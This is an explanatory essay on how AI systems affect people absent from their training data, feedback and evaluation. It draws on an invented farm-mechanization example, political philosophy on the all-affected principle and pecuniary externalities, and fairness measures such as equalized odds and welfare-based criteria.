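# Whose interests count when the people an AI system affects are missing from its data

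## People an AI system affects but has no data on

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually affect some people who supplied none of their data. A fruit picker may lose a season's work because a farm's software recommended a harvesting machine. A family may live beside a data centre that runs a chatbot none of them has used. Such people are absent parties, meaning that an AI system changes their welfare but they supply none of its training data, feedback or evaluation. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists disagree about when the interests of absent parties should count and how to count them.

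### Training data, human feedback and evaluation

Training data are the examples from which a system learns. For software that predicts crop yields, they might be past harvests. For a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, they are mostly text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, describes how developers train a model. Developers and data workers first collect and clean raw material, which for the leading models comes from across the internet. They then run billions or trillions of examples through a neural network, a web of simple calculating units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between units whenever the output is wrong. After weeks or months, the network has learned the patterns in the examples. The model can only extrapolate to whatever the examples leave out.

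Human feedback usually comes later. People judge the model's outputs, and developers use those judgements to adjust the model further, with a positive signal for outputs the judges prefer and a negative signal for the rest. The judges may be paid raters or ordinary users who press a thumbs-up button.

Evaluation means testing a system before or after its release. The same report's glossary includes a system's "potential impacts" in its definition, which could cover effects on outsiders. But a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and its score measures how well the system did them.

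A person can be missing from one kind of data and present in another. A novelist whose books are in the training text may never have rated a model's answer. A paid rater may judge thousands of answers in English while nobody tests how the model performs in her first language.

### Users, decision subjects and absent parties

A user gives a system input and receives its output. Users are one kind of principal, a person or organization whose instructions the system was built to follow. The system's developer and business customers are also principals. A decision subject is someone the system makes a prediction or decision about. For example, when a court uses software to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, it enters the defendant's history, so the defendant has a record in the data without using the software. Absent parties are people the system affects but has no data on, such as the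 defendant's children, who may lose a parent's income because of the estimate but are likely to have no record.

Whether someone is a user or an absent party depends on the system. A picker who asks a chatbot about overtime law is a user of that chatbot, but she may be an absent party to the software used on the farm where she works.

Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* that Waze, a navigation app owned by Google, sent drivers down streets unfit for heavy traffic and had no explicit way to get feedback from residents who did not use it. Some residents got into the data by acting as users and reporting closures and heavy traffic on their own streets, so that the app would route drivers elsewhere. The harm to residents was an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction, in this case the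 one between the driver and the app.

Design researchers have older terms for people in roughly this position. In value sensitive design, a method for building technology around the values of the people it affects, indirect stakeholders are people a system can affect though they never interact with it. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) discusses a related group, people who influence AI systems without a direct contract with one, such as forum moderators and Hollywood writers. Neither term quite matches "absent party". Moderators and writers are often in the training data, and some object to being there. An indirect stakeholder may also be a decision subject. A medical example in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts patients as indirect stakeholders along with families, caregivers, insurers and hospital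 administrators, although patients, unlike caregivers, probably have records in the system.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* concedes that naming every indirect stakeholder can seem intractable. It advises designers to look for the people with little say in the design and those likely to suffer most, now or later, but it offers no formula. The task is difficult because a widely used system affects almost everybody to some degree, and designers can do little with so broad a category until someone adds a test for which effects matter.

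Most developers do not involve people who are affected by their system but do not use it. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) surveyed 130 people who work on AI, asking most of its questions about one particular system each person had worked on. Of these, 32% said their system affected people who did not use it, and 11% had involved such people in its development. For the general public, the figures were 28% and 4%. Practitioners who expected an effect on a group were not significantly more likely to involve that group than practitioners who expected none, though a sample of this size could miss a modest difference. Most respondents came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, so the exact percentages may not hold for the industry, but the gap between recognizing an effect and consulting the people affected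 is large enough to remain even if the percentages are off by a fair amount.

It is harder to say how much of the harm from AI falls on outsiders. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, classified 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most harmed people or organizations that had not directly and intentionally used the system. An earlier analysis of 639 incidents across all kinds of AI, by Velázquez and colleagues, found the reverse. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to generative AI itself, and many of their cases are deepfakes, which are fabricated images or recordings of real people. But the methods also differed, since Velázquez's team used language models to classify incidents and Li's team classified them by hand. Deepfake victims are also not fully absent from the data, because somebody usually had to put their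 picture or voice into the system. People harmed gradually are the least likely to appear in either count. The databases behind Li's study log single events, so they would not capture a wage that falls over several seasons.

### Three kinds of absence

A group can be missing from a system's data in three ways, and each calls for a different repair.

An AI system may have some records of a group, but too few to work well for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that general-purpose models underperform in languages that are less common in their training data. Overall accuracy hides this problem. If 2% of the records come from one group, and the system is wrong about all of them and right about everyone else, its overall accuracy is still 98%. More records of the same kind from that group would help.

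A group may also have no records, even though records could exist, because nobody collected them or somebody stopped. American farm wages are a recent example from outside AI. The H-2A visa lets farm employers bring in an unlimited number of foreign workers for seasonal jobs, provided this does not worsen the pay and conditions of similar workers in the United States. The Department of Labor long relied on the Farm Labor Survey to set a wage floor. That survey collected the number of workers hired, their hours and their wages from 18,000 farm operators, according to *USDA ends the Agricultural (Farm) Labor Survey*, a notice from the Economic Policy Institute, a research and advocacy group. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) ended it in August 2025, and the Labor Department turned to another survey. The Congressional Research Service's *Concise History of Wage Regulations for the H-2A Agricultural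 Worker Visa* (2026) explains that this other survey had covered only non-farm employers except for a brief period in 2011, though the department announced an extension to farms from the 2026 fiscal year.

The figures that set farm pay therefore no longer included workers hired directly by farms, though they still included workers supplied by labour contractors. On 25 August 2026 a federal court in California held the new method unlawful. According to McEowen (2026), in *Federal Court Invalidates New H-2A Wage Methodology*, one reason was that contractors' workers generally earn less, so the figures could systematically understate farm wages. The court left the method in force while the department writes another. The government knew how to collect the missing records because it had done so for decades.

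Missing people are hardest to add to a system's data when each row stands for something other than a person. In a table with one row per farm, collecting more data adds more farms, but never a row for a farm worker. A new column for the number of workers only describes the farm. In the USDA Economic Research Service's *Farm Labor*, 2022 Census of Agriculture figures put wages and contract labour at 40% of production expenses on fruit and tree nut farms, against 12% on all farms. Workers appear in those figures as a cost. If a machine replaced half of them and the share fell, the data would show a farm that had cut its wage bill, and software that maximizes farm profit would score the change as a success. No row would record where the workers went or what they now earn. Designers could give each worker a row instead, but that would mean building a different system.

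Language models complicate this scheme, because their training text may contain a great deal about farm workers but very little by them. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) examined 10.3 million English-language websites with an "about" page to study who writes the web pages that developers commonly use for training. Three-quarters of the sites belonged to organizations. Among the individuals, the largest occupational group by far was arts, design, entertainment, sports and media, followed by production, community and social service, computing, and teaching. Farm work was not in the top five. The count shows whose writing fills a large part of the web, but it cannot show how much farm workers write, because it leaves out social media, sites without an "about" page and everything in Spanish.

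Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, explain why a model may describe a group as outsiders imagine it. Web text seldom carries a label for who wrote it, and a passage that names a group is at least as likely to come from an outsider as from a member, so a model learns to continue both kinds of passage without telling them apart. To test for this effect, they prompted four models to answer questions as a member of one of 16 demographic groups, and put the same questions to members of each group and to outsiders imitating them. On questions about what life is like for the group, the models' answers as a person with impaired vision were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. The effect disappeared on narrower tasks, such as judging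 whether a message is offensive. The models date from 2023, and the groups did not include farm workers, so applying the result to them is an inference, though the mechanism applies to any group that others write about more than it writes about itself. A search of the training data for such a group would return thousands of documents, but these could still include too few in which members describe their own interests.

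### An invented example: the valley

In an invented valley, 100 of the fruit farms, 60 large and 40 medium-sized, subscribe to an AI tool that recommends when to replace hand picking with machines. The tool's data cover only those farms, with one row for each. Only subscribers send feedback on the recommendations, and the vendor tests the tool against their profits.

| Group | Number | Change for each, per year | Total per year |
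|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribing farms | 100 | +$10,000 on average | +$1,000,000 |
| Pickers | 400 | −$1,500 | −$600,000 |
| Smallholders | 50 | −$3,000 | −$150,000 |
| Neighbouring households | 200 | −$500 | −$100,000 |

The pickers lose work and pay to the machines. Many of the smallholders rent their land, and they lose it when landlords rent it to subscribers instead. The households put up with noise and lose groundwater. Consumer prices do not change, so shoppers neither gain nor lose. Losses come to $850,000 a year against gains of $1,000,000, and only the gains appear in the vendor's data.

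The smallholders have no records, but the vendor could add 50 rows for them because each runs a farm. If three of them subscribed, the data would include smallholders, but too few. The pickers and the households cannot have records as long as each row represents a farm. Noise and lost water are straightforward externalities, while the pickers and smallholders lose through the markets for labour and land. Economists use a separate term, "pecuniary effects", for effects on others that work only through prices or wages. Whether to count these in the total is an old dispute.

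### Why farm machines are a useful comparison

Much of that dispute took place over farm machinery. Mechanization changed the lives of a great many people who neither bought the machines nor had any say in their design, and it happened long enough ago for researchers to follow what became of them. Economists, courts and farm workers argued over how to count the effects, most famously those of California's mechanical tomato harvester. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a harvester picks one crop and learns nothing from data, whereas one general-purpose AI model can be used in many occupations at once and its behavior depends partly on its data. But the accounting problem is much the same, because a farm's books record a picker as an expense whether the advice to mechanize comes from a salesman or from software. The argument over how to count farm workers continues, and the plaintiff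 in the 2026 wage case was a union, the United Farm Workers.

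## When being affected gives someone a claim

A picker who loses work to a machine is worse off because of somebody else's decision. So is a baker whose customers leave for a better bakery, yet few people think the baker has a complaint. Political philosophers have tried to explain when an effect on someone gives them a claim, mostly in debates about who should vote. A separate dispute concerns losses that come through prices and wages, as the picker's does.

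### The all-affected principle

In its broadest form, the all-affected principle requires decision-makers to count the interests of everyone a decision affects. Many of its defenders mean something stronger, that all these people should have a say. Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) argues for the stronger version in roughly these steps:

1. A democracy needs an electorate before it can hold a vote, so it cannot choose its first electorate by voting.
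2. Some electorates are plainly wrong. If any electorate would do, white-ruled Rhodesia could count as a democracy.
3. Countries usually draw their electorates from people who share a territory or a history. This makes sense because such people's actions tend to affect one another.
4. Territory and history are therefore only rough signs of what matters, which is that people's interests are linked.
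5. The electorate should therefore consist of everyone whose interests are at stake.

Goodin's example is a fishing quota, which binds only a country's own fishermen but affects foreign ones too.

It is much easier to show that a decision-maker must weigh everyone's interests than to show that everyone affected should have a vote. A loss matters whoever bears it, and a decision-maker who ignores a loss treats it as if it did not matter. The case for a vote depends on a further claim, that people's interests are treated fairly only if those people share in the decision. Anna Stilz separates the two claims in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* (2024), pointing out that a benevolent monarch might consider every subject's interests and still leave the subjects with no power. She thinks almost every moral view accepts some duty to consider the people one affects, so the real disagreement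 is about whether those people should have a say.

In *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, Miller (2020) denies that having an interest at stake is enough to entitle someone to a say. A selection committee should judge each job applicant impartially, but nobody thinks the applicants should sit on the committee. On Miller's view, people can generally demand "due consideration" instead. This sometimes means that decision-makers should consult them and, more rarely, include them in the body that decides.

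Giving people a vote may also fail to protect them. Stilz imagines factories in Peru whose smoke drifts into Bolivia. If 30 million Peruvians and 10 million Bolivians voted together on emissions, and nearly all the Peruvians put their own jobs first, the Bolivians would lose. An international commission that had to hear their case and let them appeal might treat them more fairly.

In the invented valley, the AI tool would lose by 650 votes to 100 if each farm, picker, smallholder and neighbouring household had one vote, although it gains the farms more dollars than it costs everyone else. If votes were proportional to dollars at stake, it would win by 1,000,000 to 850,000. Angell and Huseby discuss similar proportional voting in *The All Affected Principle*, with votes based on interests instead of dollars. Goodin warns in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024) that people would exaggerate their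 stakes to get more votes. He prefers one vote each for representatives who handle many issues, so that differences in stakes roughly even out. A vote on the tool alone would lack that safeguard.

### Nozick's suitors

The best-known objection to the principle comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Four men propose marriage to one woman. Her decision will greatly affect all of them, but it would be absurd for the five to vote on whom she marries.

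In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin replies that the all-affected principle settles only who votes on matters that ought to go to a vote. He treats which matters those are as a separate question, and holds that majorities may not enter a private sphere. Stilz thinks this concedes too much. Harvard rejected 35,315 applicants in 2016, more people than its students and faculty combined. If those applicants had had votes on admissions, they could have admitted themselves, but Stilz thinks the choice belongs to Harvard alone. She says the same of the Navajo Nation's choice of language for its schools, although it affects textbook sellers and English teachers. If individuals, universities and nations can all have a right to decide alone, then who has a say depends mostly on a theory of those rights.

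That seems right about votes, but it doesn't remove the duty to weigh interests. Stilz herself says that the woman should consider her suitors' feelings and that justice forbids Harvard to reject applicants because of their race. Owen, in *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012), rejects Nozick's dismissal of the principle but also doubts that being affected gives someone a right to join an electorate. He concludes that it creates a duty of justification, which in the valley would mean that the farms owe the pickers reasons.

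A farm's choice of machinery is also less private than a marriage. Endörfer (2021), in *Should market harms be an exception to the Harm Principle?*, observes that forcing someone to marry would severely limit her autonomy, and doubts that restricting what a company may buy and sell would have a similar effect. The example of the suitors is a good reason not to give pickers a vote on every purchase a farm makes, but it doesn't justify ignoring their lost wages.

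### How many people does a decision affect?

Goodin found a difficulty in his own principle. Suppose the valley's council must decide whether to allow the AI tool. If it refuses, the pickers carry on as before, and the decision seems not to have affected them. If it agrees, they lose pay. Whether the pickers belonged in the vote then depends on its outcome, which nobody can know when drawing up the list of voters.

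Goodin concluded that the list of voters must include everyone who could be affected by any possible outcome. But the possible outcomes depend on the agenda, and a council could put almost anything on it. He wrote that the principle would then mean "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". Since that is impossible, he suggested a body of international law under which affected people could claim compensation.

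Owen defends the narrower version, which counts only the people a decision actually affects. One defense is that a refusal affects the pickers too, because it spares them a loss. This works once the options are fixed, but somebody still has to decide what they are.

The problem is less serious for weighing interests than for voting. An official can consider the interests of a million people without giving any of them a vote, and can ignore effects too small to matter. The official can also weigh the interests of babies and others who cannot vote. *Defining the demos* points out that some beings have interests without being agents, so giving a vote to every being with interests is a mistake. The paper favors limiting what a democracy may do to people over letting more people decide.

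### Whether only coercion earns a say

Miller thinks the rival all-subjected principle is usually a better way to decide who should vote. It gives people a claim to a say if a government or similar body can bind them with its rules, normally by threatening force. Such rules shape people's whole lives by opening some options and closing others, and a vote gives them some protection against domination.

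Critics reply that this test does not keep the electorate small either. Many states claim the right to prosecute foreigners for terrorism or counterfeiting wherever the crime happens, so nearly everyone is subject to some foreign law. Miller answers that a law most people will never encounter does not shape their lives. Abizadeh (2010) offers a harder case in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*. He argues that foreigners should have a right to take part in deciding border policy because states use force to keep them out. Miller also admits that his test is sometimes too narrow. When a residents' association plans to plant trees and repaint buildings, a resident should be able to join in, even though the association forces nobody to do anything.

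Under the coercion test, farm workers would have no claim to vote on the software of a vendor that recommends harvesting machines, because the vendor does not coerce them. But foreign workers on H-2A visas live under American immigration and labour law for months at a time and cannot vote in federal elections, so the test arguably gives them a better claim to a say over those laws than over the machines. The duty to weigh farm workers' interests does not depend on this test.

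### Losses that come through prices and wages

Even the duty to weigh interests may not help a picker if her kind of loss does not count. Economists call the neighbours' loss of groundwater a real externality, because a farm has used up water they relied on. The pickers' lost pay is a pecuniary effect, because machines reduce demand for their work without damaging their health or property.

Both fit the usual formal definition of an externality, in which a change in something one person controls, y, changes another person's welfare, W (∂W/∂y ≠ 0). Economists nevertheless tend to set pecuniary effects aside, because another person's gain offsets the loss. If wages fall by $10 a day, a picker who works 100 days loses $1,000 and her employer saves the same amount. Friedman, in *When a Pecuniary Externality Isn't*, gives the example of a new doctor who drives down other doctors' fees. The other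 doctors lose, but their patients gain as much.

In complete and competitive markets, a change in prices transfers money between people without wasting anything. Taxing the new doctor for the harm to the others would discourage a useful service. But the state should tax a polluter, who otherwise pays too little for the damage and so pollutes too much.

This reasoning is easy to misapply. An analyst who leaves out the loss from a transfer must also leave out the matching gain. In the valley, the pickers and smallholders lose $750,000 between them through the markets for labour and land. If all of that is a transfer, the farms' $1,000,000 gain includes the same $750,000. With both sides left out, the farms gain $250,000, the neighbours lose $100,000, and the valley is $150,000 better off. Someone who drops the $750,000 loss but keeps the farms' full gain will report a benefit of $900,000.

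The reasoning also depends on what workers can earn elsewhere. Suppose a farm pays a picker $150 a day, and a machine would do her work for $130. The farm saves $20 a day by switching. If she can earn $145 elsewhere, she loses $5, and she and the farm together are $15 better off. If the best other work open to her pays $60, she loses $90, and together they are $70 worse off. The farm buys the machine either way, because it compares the machine's cost only with her wage. The second case would hardly arise in a perfectly competitive labour market, where her wage would be close to what she could earn elsewhere, but it could easily arise in a valley with one main crop.

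Missing markets cause similar problems. A picker generally cannot buy insurance against her trade disappearing, and a smallholder who could farm a field profitably may be unable to borrow enough to outbid a larger farm for it. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that when markets are incomplete or information is imperfect, pecuniary effects generally change efficiency. A government therefore cannot ignore wage losses on the general ground that pecuniary effects leave efficiency unchanged, though the result does not establish which machines it should tax.

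Distribution matters even if every market works perfectly. In *Market harms and market benefits*, Wilkinson cites evidence that a dollar is worth about a tenth as much to someone ten times richer. Total welfare therefore rises when money moves from rich to poor and falls when it moves the other way. When foreign demand pushed the price of quinoa from $350 to as much as $2,770 a tonne, the gains went largely to farmers in Peru and Bolivia. In Peru, the typical quinoa farmer earned about a third as much as the typical quinoa consumer. By the same reasoning, anyone who counts the wages a picker loses to machines as a harm must count any resulting fall in food prices as a benefit.

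### Whether such losses wrong anyone

A loss can count in a total of gains and losses without giving the person who bears it a complaint. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a lacemaker with a cupboard full of lace ready to sell. Someone else then invents a machine that makes nearly identical lace cheaply. The lacemaker's stock loses value, but Thomson thought the inventor had clearly not violated her rights.

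Kogelmann and Carroll (2024), in *The Moral Status of Pecuniary Externalities*, develop this view using an example of Endörfer's. Ann sells apples for a living until a company sets up next to her with cheap pears and takes all her customers. If she had a right not to face competition, everybody else would have it too, including the pear company, and Ann's own stall would violate it. She also can't have a right to a successful business, since the state would have to make people shop there or subsidize every failing shop. The most she could claim is a right to reasonably satisfying work. Kogelmann and Carroll think the pear company does not violate that right as long as other such work is available, which they expect under normal conditions.

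Their argument against a right to be free of competition is convincing. But whether a farm worker has a claim depends almost entirely on whether there are other jobs, which is a question of fact. Wilkinson finds competition harmless in cases like the lacemaker's because little is at stake, the winner gains about as much as the loser loses, and the loser was trying to do the same to the winner. None of these conditions clearly holds when a picker loses her only income to the farm that employed her.

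Friedrich Hayek thought that people who profit from the market have agreed to accept its losses. Endörfer replies that staying in a trade is weak evidence of consent. Ann could switch to selling lemons at some cost, just as villagers downstream of a polluting factory could move away, but nobody thinks the villagers consent to the pollution by staying. People with savings may reasonably accept the market's risks, but someone who could starve after one bad season may have no good reason to accept them and no alternative.

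Endörfer concludes that the state has some reason to intervene when harms are severe, whether or not they come through prices, though other reasons may outweigh it. He also objects to relying only on unemployment benefits, because all taxpayers then pay for a loss that particular companies and their customers caused. This objection is less persuasive, since a company that switches to better machines has usually done nothing blameworthy, and spreading the cost widely may be the fairest way to help. Barrera (2011) argues that the community has a duty to step in when price changes do severe damage. The arguments so far give the pickers a claim to have their losses counted and to get help with the serious ones, but fall well short of giving them a right to stop the machines.

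### A picker, a neighbour and a smallholder

Moral theories rank the valley's losers differently. A picker there loses $1,500 a year, a neighbouring household $500 and a smallholder $3,000.

A utilitarian adds up everyone's welfare and prefers the outcome with the larger total. She does not care whether a loss comes through wages or through noise, so all three count in the same way. The pickers matter most as a group because together they lose the most. In dollars, the tool's gains exceed its losses by $150,000. But if a dollar is worth even 18% more to the people who lose than to the farm owners, total welfare falls. Many pickers probably earn so much less than the owners that a dollar is worth far more than 18% extra to them.

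Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Objections are considered one person at a time, so an objection does not grow stronger because others share it. The smallholder's objection now comes first, since nobody else loses as much. A rule that let farms adopt the tool and owe nothing would leave the smallholder without land. Under a rule that made them compensate everyone, the farms would pay $850,000 and still keep $1,500 each on average. They could object that they had lost most of their gain, but a smaller gain is easier to bear than the loss of a livelihood. The smallholder would still have an objection if the farms could have paid but did not.

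The neighbour's complaint involves the least money but is the hardest to answer. Scanlon's theory can take into account that nearly everyone benefits from a competitive economy, including people who sometimes lose a job to it. Nobody benefits in that way from a rule that lets farms drain other people's wells.

John Rawls's principles of justice apply mainly to a society's basic institutions, rather than to whether one farm should buy one machine. A Rawlsian would ask whether the rules on property, work and tax make the worst-off group as well off as possible, once everyone has equal liberties and fair opportunities. The picker probably belongs to that group, and her claim is against the state, for a minimum income and an economy in which people who want work can find it. Rawls would also have governments use taxes and subsidies where prices fail to reflect social costs, which covers the neighbour's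 groundwater. The smallholder's claim is harder to support because, although she loses most, the rules are not judged by her loss if she is still better off than the pickers. Her best argument is that large holdings are driving out small ones, since Rawls also wanted taxes and property law to prevent concentrations of wealth that threaten equal liberty and opportunity.

### People nobody can name yet

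The vendor of the valley's tool could predict that some pickers would lose work, but not which ones. The economist Thomas Schelling noticed in 1968 that people will send money to save one sick child they have read about, but care little about a tax that would prevent several unnamed deaths. This difference in sympathy doesn't settle whether unnamed people have weaker claims.

Suppose the pickers' $600,000 loss falls on only 40 of the 400, who lose $15,000 each, and nobody can tell in advance who they will be. Some contractualists judge a policy by each person's prospects beforehand. Each picker has a one-in-ten chance of losing $15,000, an expected loss of $1,500, so they would consider her complaint mild. Others judge a policy by how people will actually end up. Since 40 people are certain to lose $15,000, each of them has a serious complaint on this view, whoever they turn out to be.

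Looking only at final outcomes seems too strict, because it could rule out vaccines and air travel, which help almost everyone and kill a few. Both are easy to defend beforehand, since most people would accept the small risk for the benefit. The pickers have no such reason to accept their risk, because prices in the shops do not change and they get nothing in return.

It makes sense to give a loss less weight when it might not happen, but not knowing the losers' names is a poor reason to do so. If missing names weakened a claim, a company could owe people less by not finding out who they were. A loss can also be hidden when it happens in small steps. One more farm subscribing may not noticeably change the valley's wages, although 100 farms together do. Wilkinson makes a similar point about shopping. A single purchase might have only a one-in-a-million chance of changing a price, but if it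 does, the change is a million times the average effect of a purchase. A shopper who ignores that chance every time can, over the years, do as much expected harm as someone who makes one very large purchase.

The valley's pickers are missing from the data. Their names are easy to find on the farms' payrolls, but the vendor has no commercial reason to ask for them.

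## What fairness measures leave out

A vendor that wanted to show its tool was fair would probably use one of the fairness measures that computer scientists have developed. Most of these compare groups within a system's own data, so a tool can score well on them while people outside the data lose their livelihoods.

### Equalized odds

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a measure called equalized odds. It applies to a system that makes a prediction Ŷ about an outcome Y for members of different groups A. In the simplest case the prediction and the outcome are each either 1 (yes) or 0 (no). The system satisfies equalized odds if

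P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) is the same for every group a, both when y = 1 and when y = 0.

For a bank, Y = 1 might mean that an applicant would repay a loan. Equalized odds requires the bank's software to approve the same share of every group among applicants who would repay, and the same share of every group among those who would default. Hardt and colleagues preferred this to an older measure, demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates overall. A bank could achieve demographic parity by approving qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from another. Perfectly accurate predictions always satisfy equalized odds but can fail demographic parity.

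In the invented valley, Y = 1 means that a harvesting machine would pay for itself on a farm, and Ŷ = 1 means that the tool recommends one. Suppose the tool performs as follows:

| | Large farms | Medium farms |
|---|---|---|
| Machine would pay | 40 | 20 |
| Of these, tool recommends it | 36 (90%) | 18 (90%) |
| Machine would not pay | 20 | 20 |
| Of these, tool recommends it anyway | 2 (10%) | 2 (10%) |

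The rates match in both rows, so the tool satisfies equalized odds. The pickers, smallholders and neighbouring households are not in the table. Adding "pickers" as a third group would not help, because the tool makes no recommendations about pickers, so their rate would be zero divided by zero.

The outcome Y also leaves out the pickers, because it records only whether a machine is profitable for the farm. A more accurate tool could make the pickers worse off. A perfect tool would recommend machines to exactly the 60 farms where they are profitable, and two more large farms would buy them than under the present tool.

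Hardt and colleagues call their measure "oblivious" because it depends only on the joint statistics of the prediction, the outcome and the group. They proved that no oblivious measure can distinguish between certain situations that people might judge differently. The valley is a simple example of this problem. A second valley could have an identical table of farms, but with every displaced picker immediately finding an equally good job. Equalized odds would give both valleys the same result, as would any other oblivious measure.

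### Fairness measures as tests for discrimination

This is hardly a defect in equalized odds if the measure is meant to detect discrimination. Hardt and colleagues presented it as a "criterion for discrimination against a specified sensitive attribute", with lending, hiring and criminal justice in mind. If the valley's tool gave medium farms worse advice than large ones, the measure would show it. That would be useful to the owners of those farms, even if the measure misses other problems.

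That is a good defense of the measure, but passing the test doesn't entitle a vendor to call its tool fair. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as employment and criminal justice, and that software is only one part of these. They say that most research on fair machine learning looks at a model's inputs and outputs and leaves out the people and institutions around it. Their main example is software that estimates whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. A developer may guarantee that the scores keep racial disparities below some limit, but the guarantee can fail if judges follow some scores and ignore others.

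Selbst and colleagues also warn against starting with the technology and working outwards, because then the question of whether to build it never comes up. A comparison of large and medium farms has this problem, since it cannot show whether the valley would be better off without the tool. Selbst and colleagues accept that designers cannot model all of society, and suggest including at least one social element alongside the technical ones. This would help, but a vendor could follow the advice by studying how farm managers react to recommendations and still ignore the pickers.

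Research on search engines and recommendation systems has a similar gap. In *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022) use the term "side stakeholders" for people who are affected by a platform's recommendations but neither use them nor supply the things recommended. Their examples include food-delivery drivers and people who live on streets that navigation apps send traffic down. They found comparatively little published work on such people.

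### Which absences the usual repairs can fix

Reweighting is the simplest of several ways developers can help groups that their data represent badly. If three of the valley's 50 smallholders subscribed, the developer could count each one's record about 17 times, so that together they had the influence of 50. This can help a group with too few records, although three farms may be a poor guide to the other 47. It can't help a group with no records, because there is nothing to reweight. Collecting new data could bring in the smallholders, but it would not bring in the pickers as long as each row stands for a farm.

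A more ambitious method is to train a model for the group it serves worst. Ordinary training looks for the model settings θ with the lowest average loss, where loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, looked instead for the settings that solve

min over θ of [ max over g in G of the average loss in group g ].

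G is a list of groups that the developer defines in advance, and every training example needs a label for its group. In one test, a network was trained to tell water birds from land birds using 4,795 photographs, only 56 of which showed water birds on land. After ordinary training, it was right 97.3% of the time overall but only 60.0% of the time for the worst group. Changing the formula alone did not reliably fix this, because a large network can fit every training example, which leaves no worst group to improve. When Sagawa and colleagues also stopped training early, accuracy for the worst group rose to 86.0%, while overall accuracy fell to 93.2%.

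The method resembles Rawls's concern for the worst off, but it takes the maximum only over the groups in G. If G contains only large and medium farms, the group it treats as worst off will always be a group of farms, however much the pickers lose.

Adding smallholders to G would get them better advice but would not protect their land. Suppose a smallholder receives perfect advice about her farm, then loses her lease because a neighbour also received perfect advice and outbid her. The training loss for both farms is zero. She is in the data but lacks standing with respect to her lease, meaning that her interest in keeping it isn't counted.

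Fairness audits are also harder when records lack labels such as race or sex. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) used American census survey data to simulate audits that each compared five ways of building a model and recommended one. Hiding some or all of the labels from the training process changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning an audit with complete labels and a different random seed changed it in 53.8%. Missing labels therefore seem to affect an audit's recommendation less than its ordinary randomness does, though part of the difference is probably because the reruns also drew different samples of the data.

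Fairness measures are reassuring only about people who have a record in the data. An auditor can count the records that lack a label and report, for example, that they make up 40% of the total. But to work out what share of the affected people have no record at all, someone must first find out who is affected.

### Measures based on welfare

Tomar also found that adjusting models to meet equalized odds lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both across the population and for the worst-served group. Groups became more equal mainly because the models got worse for everyone. An auditor following Tomar's rules would not recommend most of the adjusted models because they were too inaccurate, but the result illustrates a general weakness of measuring only equality.

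Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, had proposed a way around this. In their example, one model gives each of five people a benefit of 0.8, and another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. A measure of equality favors the first, although four people do better under the second and the fifth does only slightly worse. Heidari and colleagues would have the developer choose as if behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, knowing that she will be one of these people but not which one. Their measure is the average utility of the n people in the data:

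W = (1/n) Σ bᵢ^α, with 0 < α < 1.

Here bᵢ is the benefit that person i gets from the model's prediction. Because α is below 1, an extra unit of benefit adds less for someone who already has a lot.

This measure would show when a tool is equally bad for everyone, but in the valley n is 100, which covers only the farms. Someone who knew only that she would be one of the farms would welcome a tool worth an average of $10,000 a year to her. If the veil covered all 750 farms, pickers, smallholders and households, she would have a 13% chance of being a farm and an 87% chance of losing, with an average gain of $200, and a cautious person could easily refuse the tool.

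One of the axioms behind the measure supports widening the veil. It lets an analyst ignore people whose benefits are the same under every model the developer might choose, but gives no reason to ignore people whose benefits change. Adding rows to the data for the missing people would not be enough, because Heidari and colleagues define benefit by comparing the prediction a person received with the one she deserved, and a picker receives no prediction. The vendor would need another way to measure her welfare, perhaps the change in her earnings over a season.

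A more general formula appears in a position paper by Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, which they revised in 2026:

welfare = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎~D [ w(x) · u(x, y; π) ].

The policy π determines who gets what, and u is the resulting utility for a person with features x and outcome y. The weight w(x) can make some people count for more, such as those on low incomes. E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎~D means the average over a population D. Ordinary accuracy is a special case in which a correct prediction is worth one unit to everybody and all the weights are equal. Rosenfeld and Xu object that fairness constraints can equalize benefits but cannot express their total size.

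Their formula could include the pickers if D covered them and u measured their pay. But in the paper, D is generally a population of users, and no choice of weights can help someone outside it. Welfare-based measures are still an improvement, because they can represent a picker's loss once someone includes her.

Other researchers start with the effect on society. According to *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021), Kasy and Abebe proposed examining how a decision-making algorithm changes inequality, and who has the power to make the decisions. A study of inequality across the whole valley would cover the pickers even if they were missing from the tool's data, though somebody would have to collect data on their incomes separately.

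### What an incomplete estimate costs

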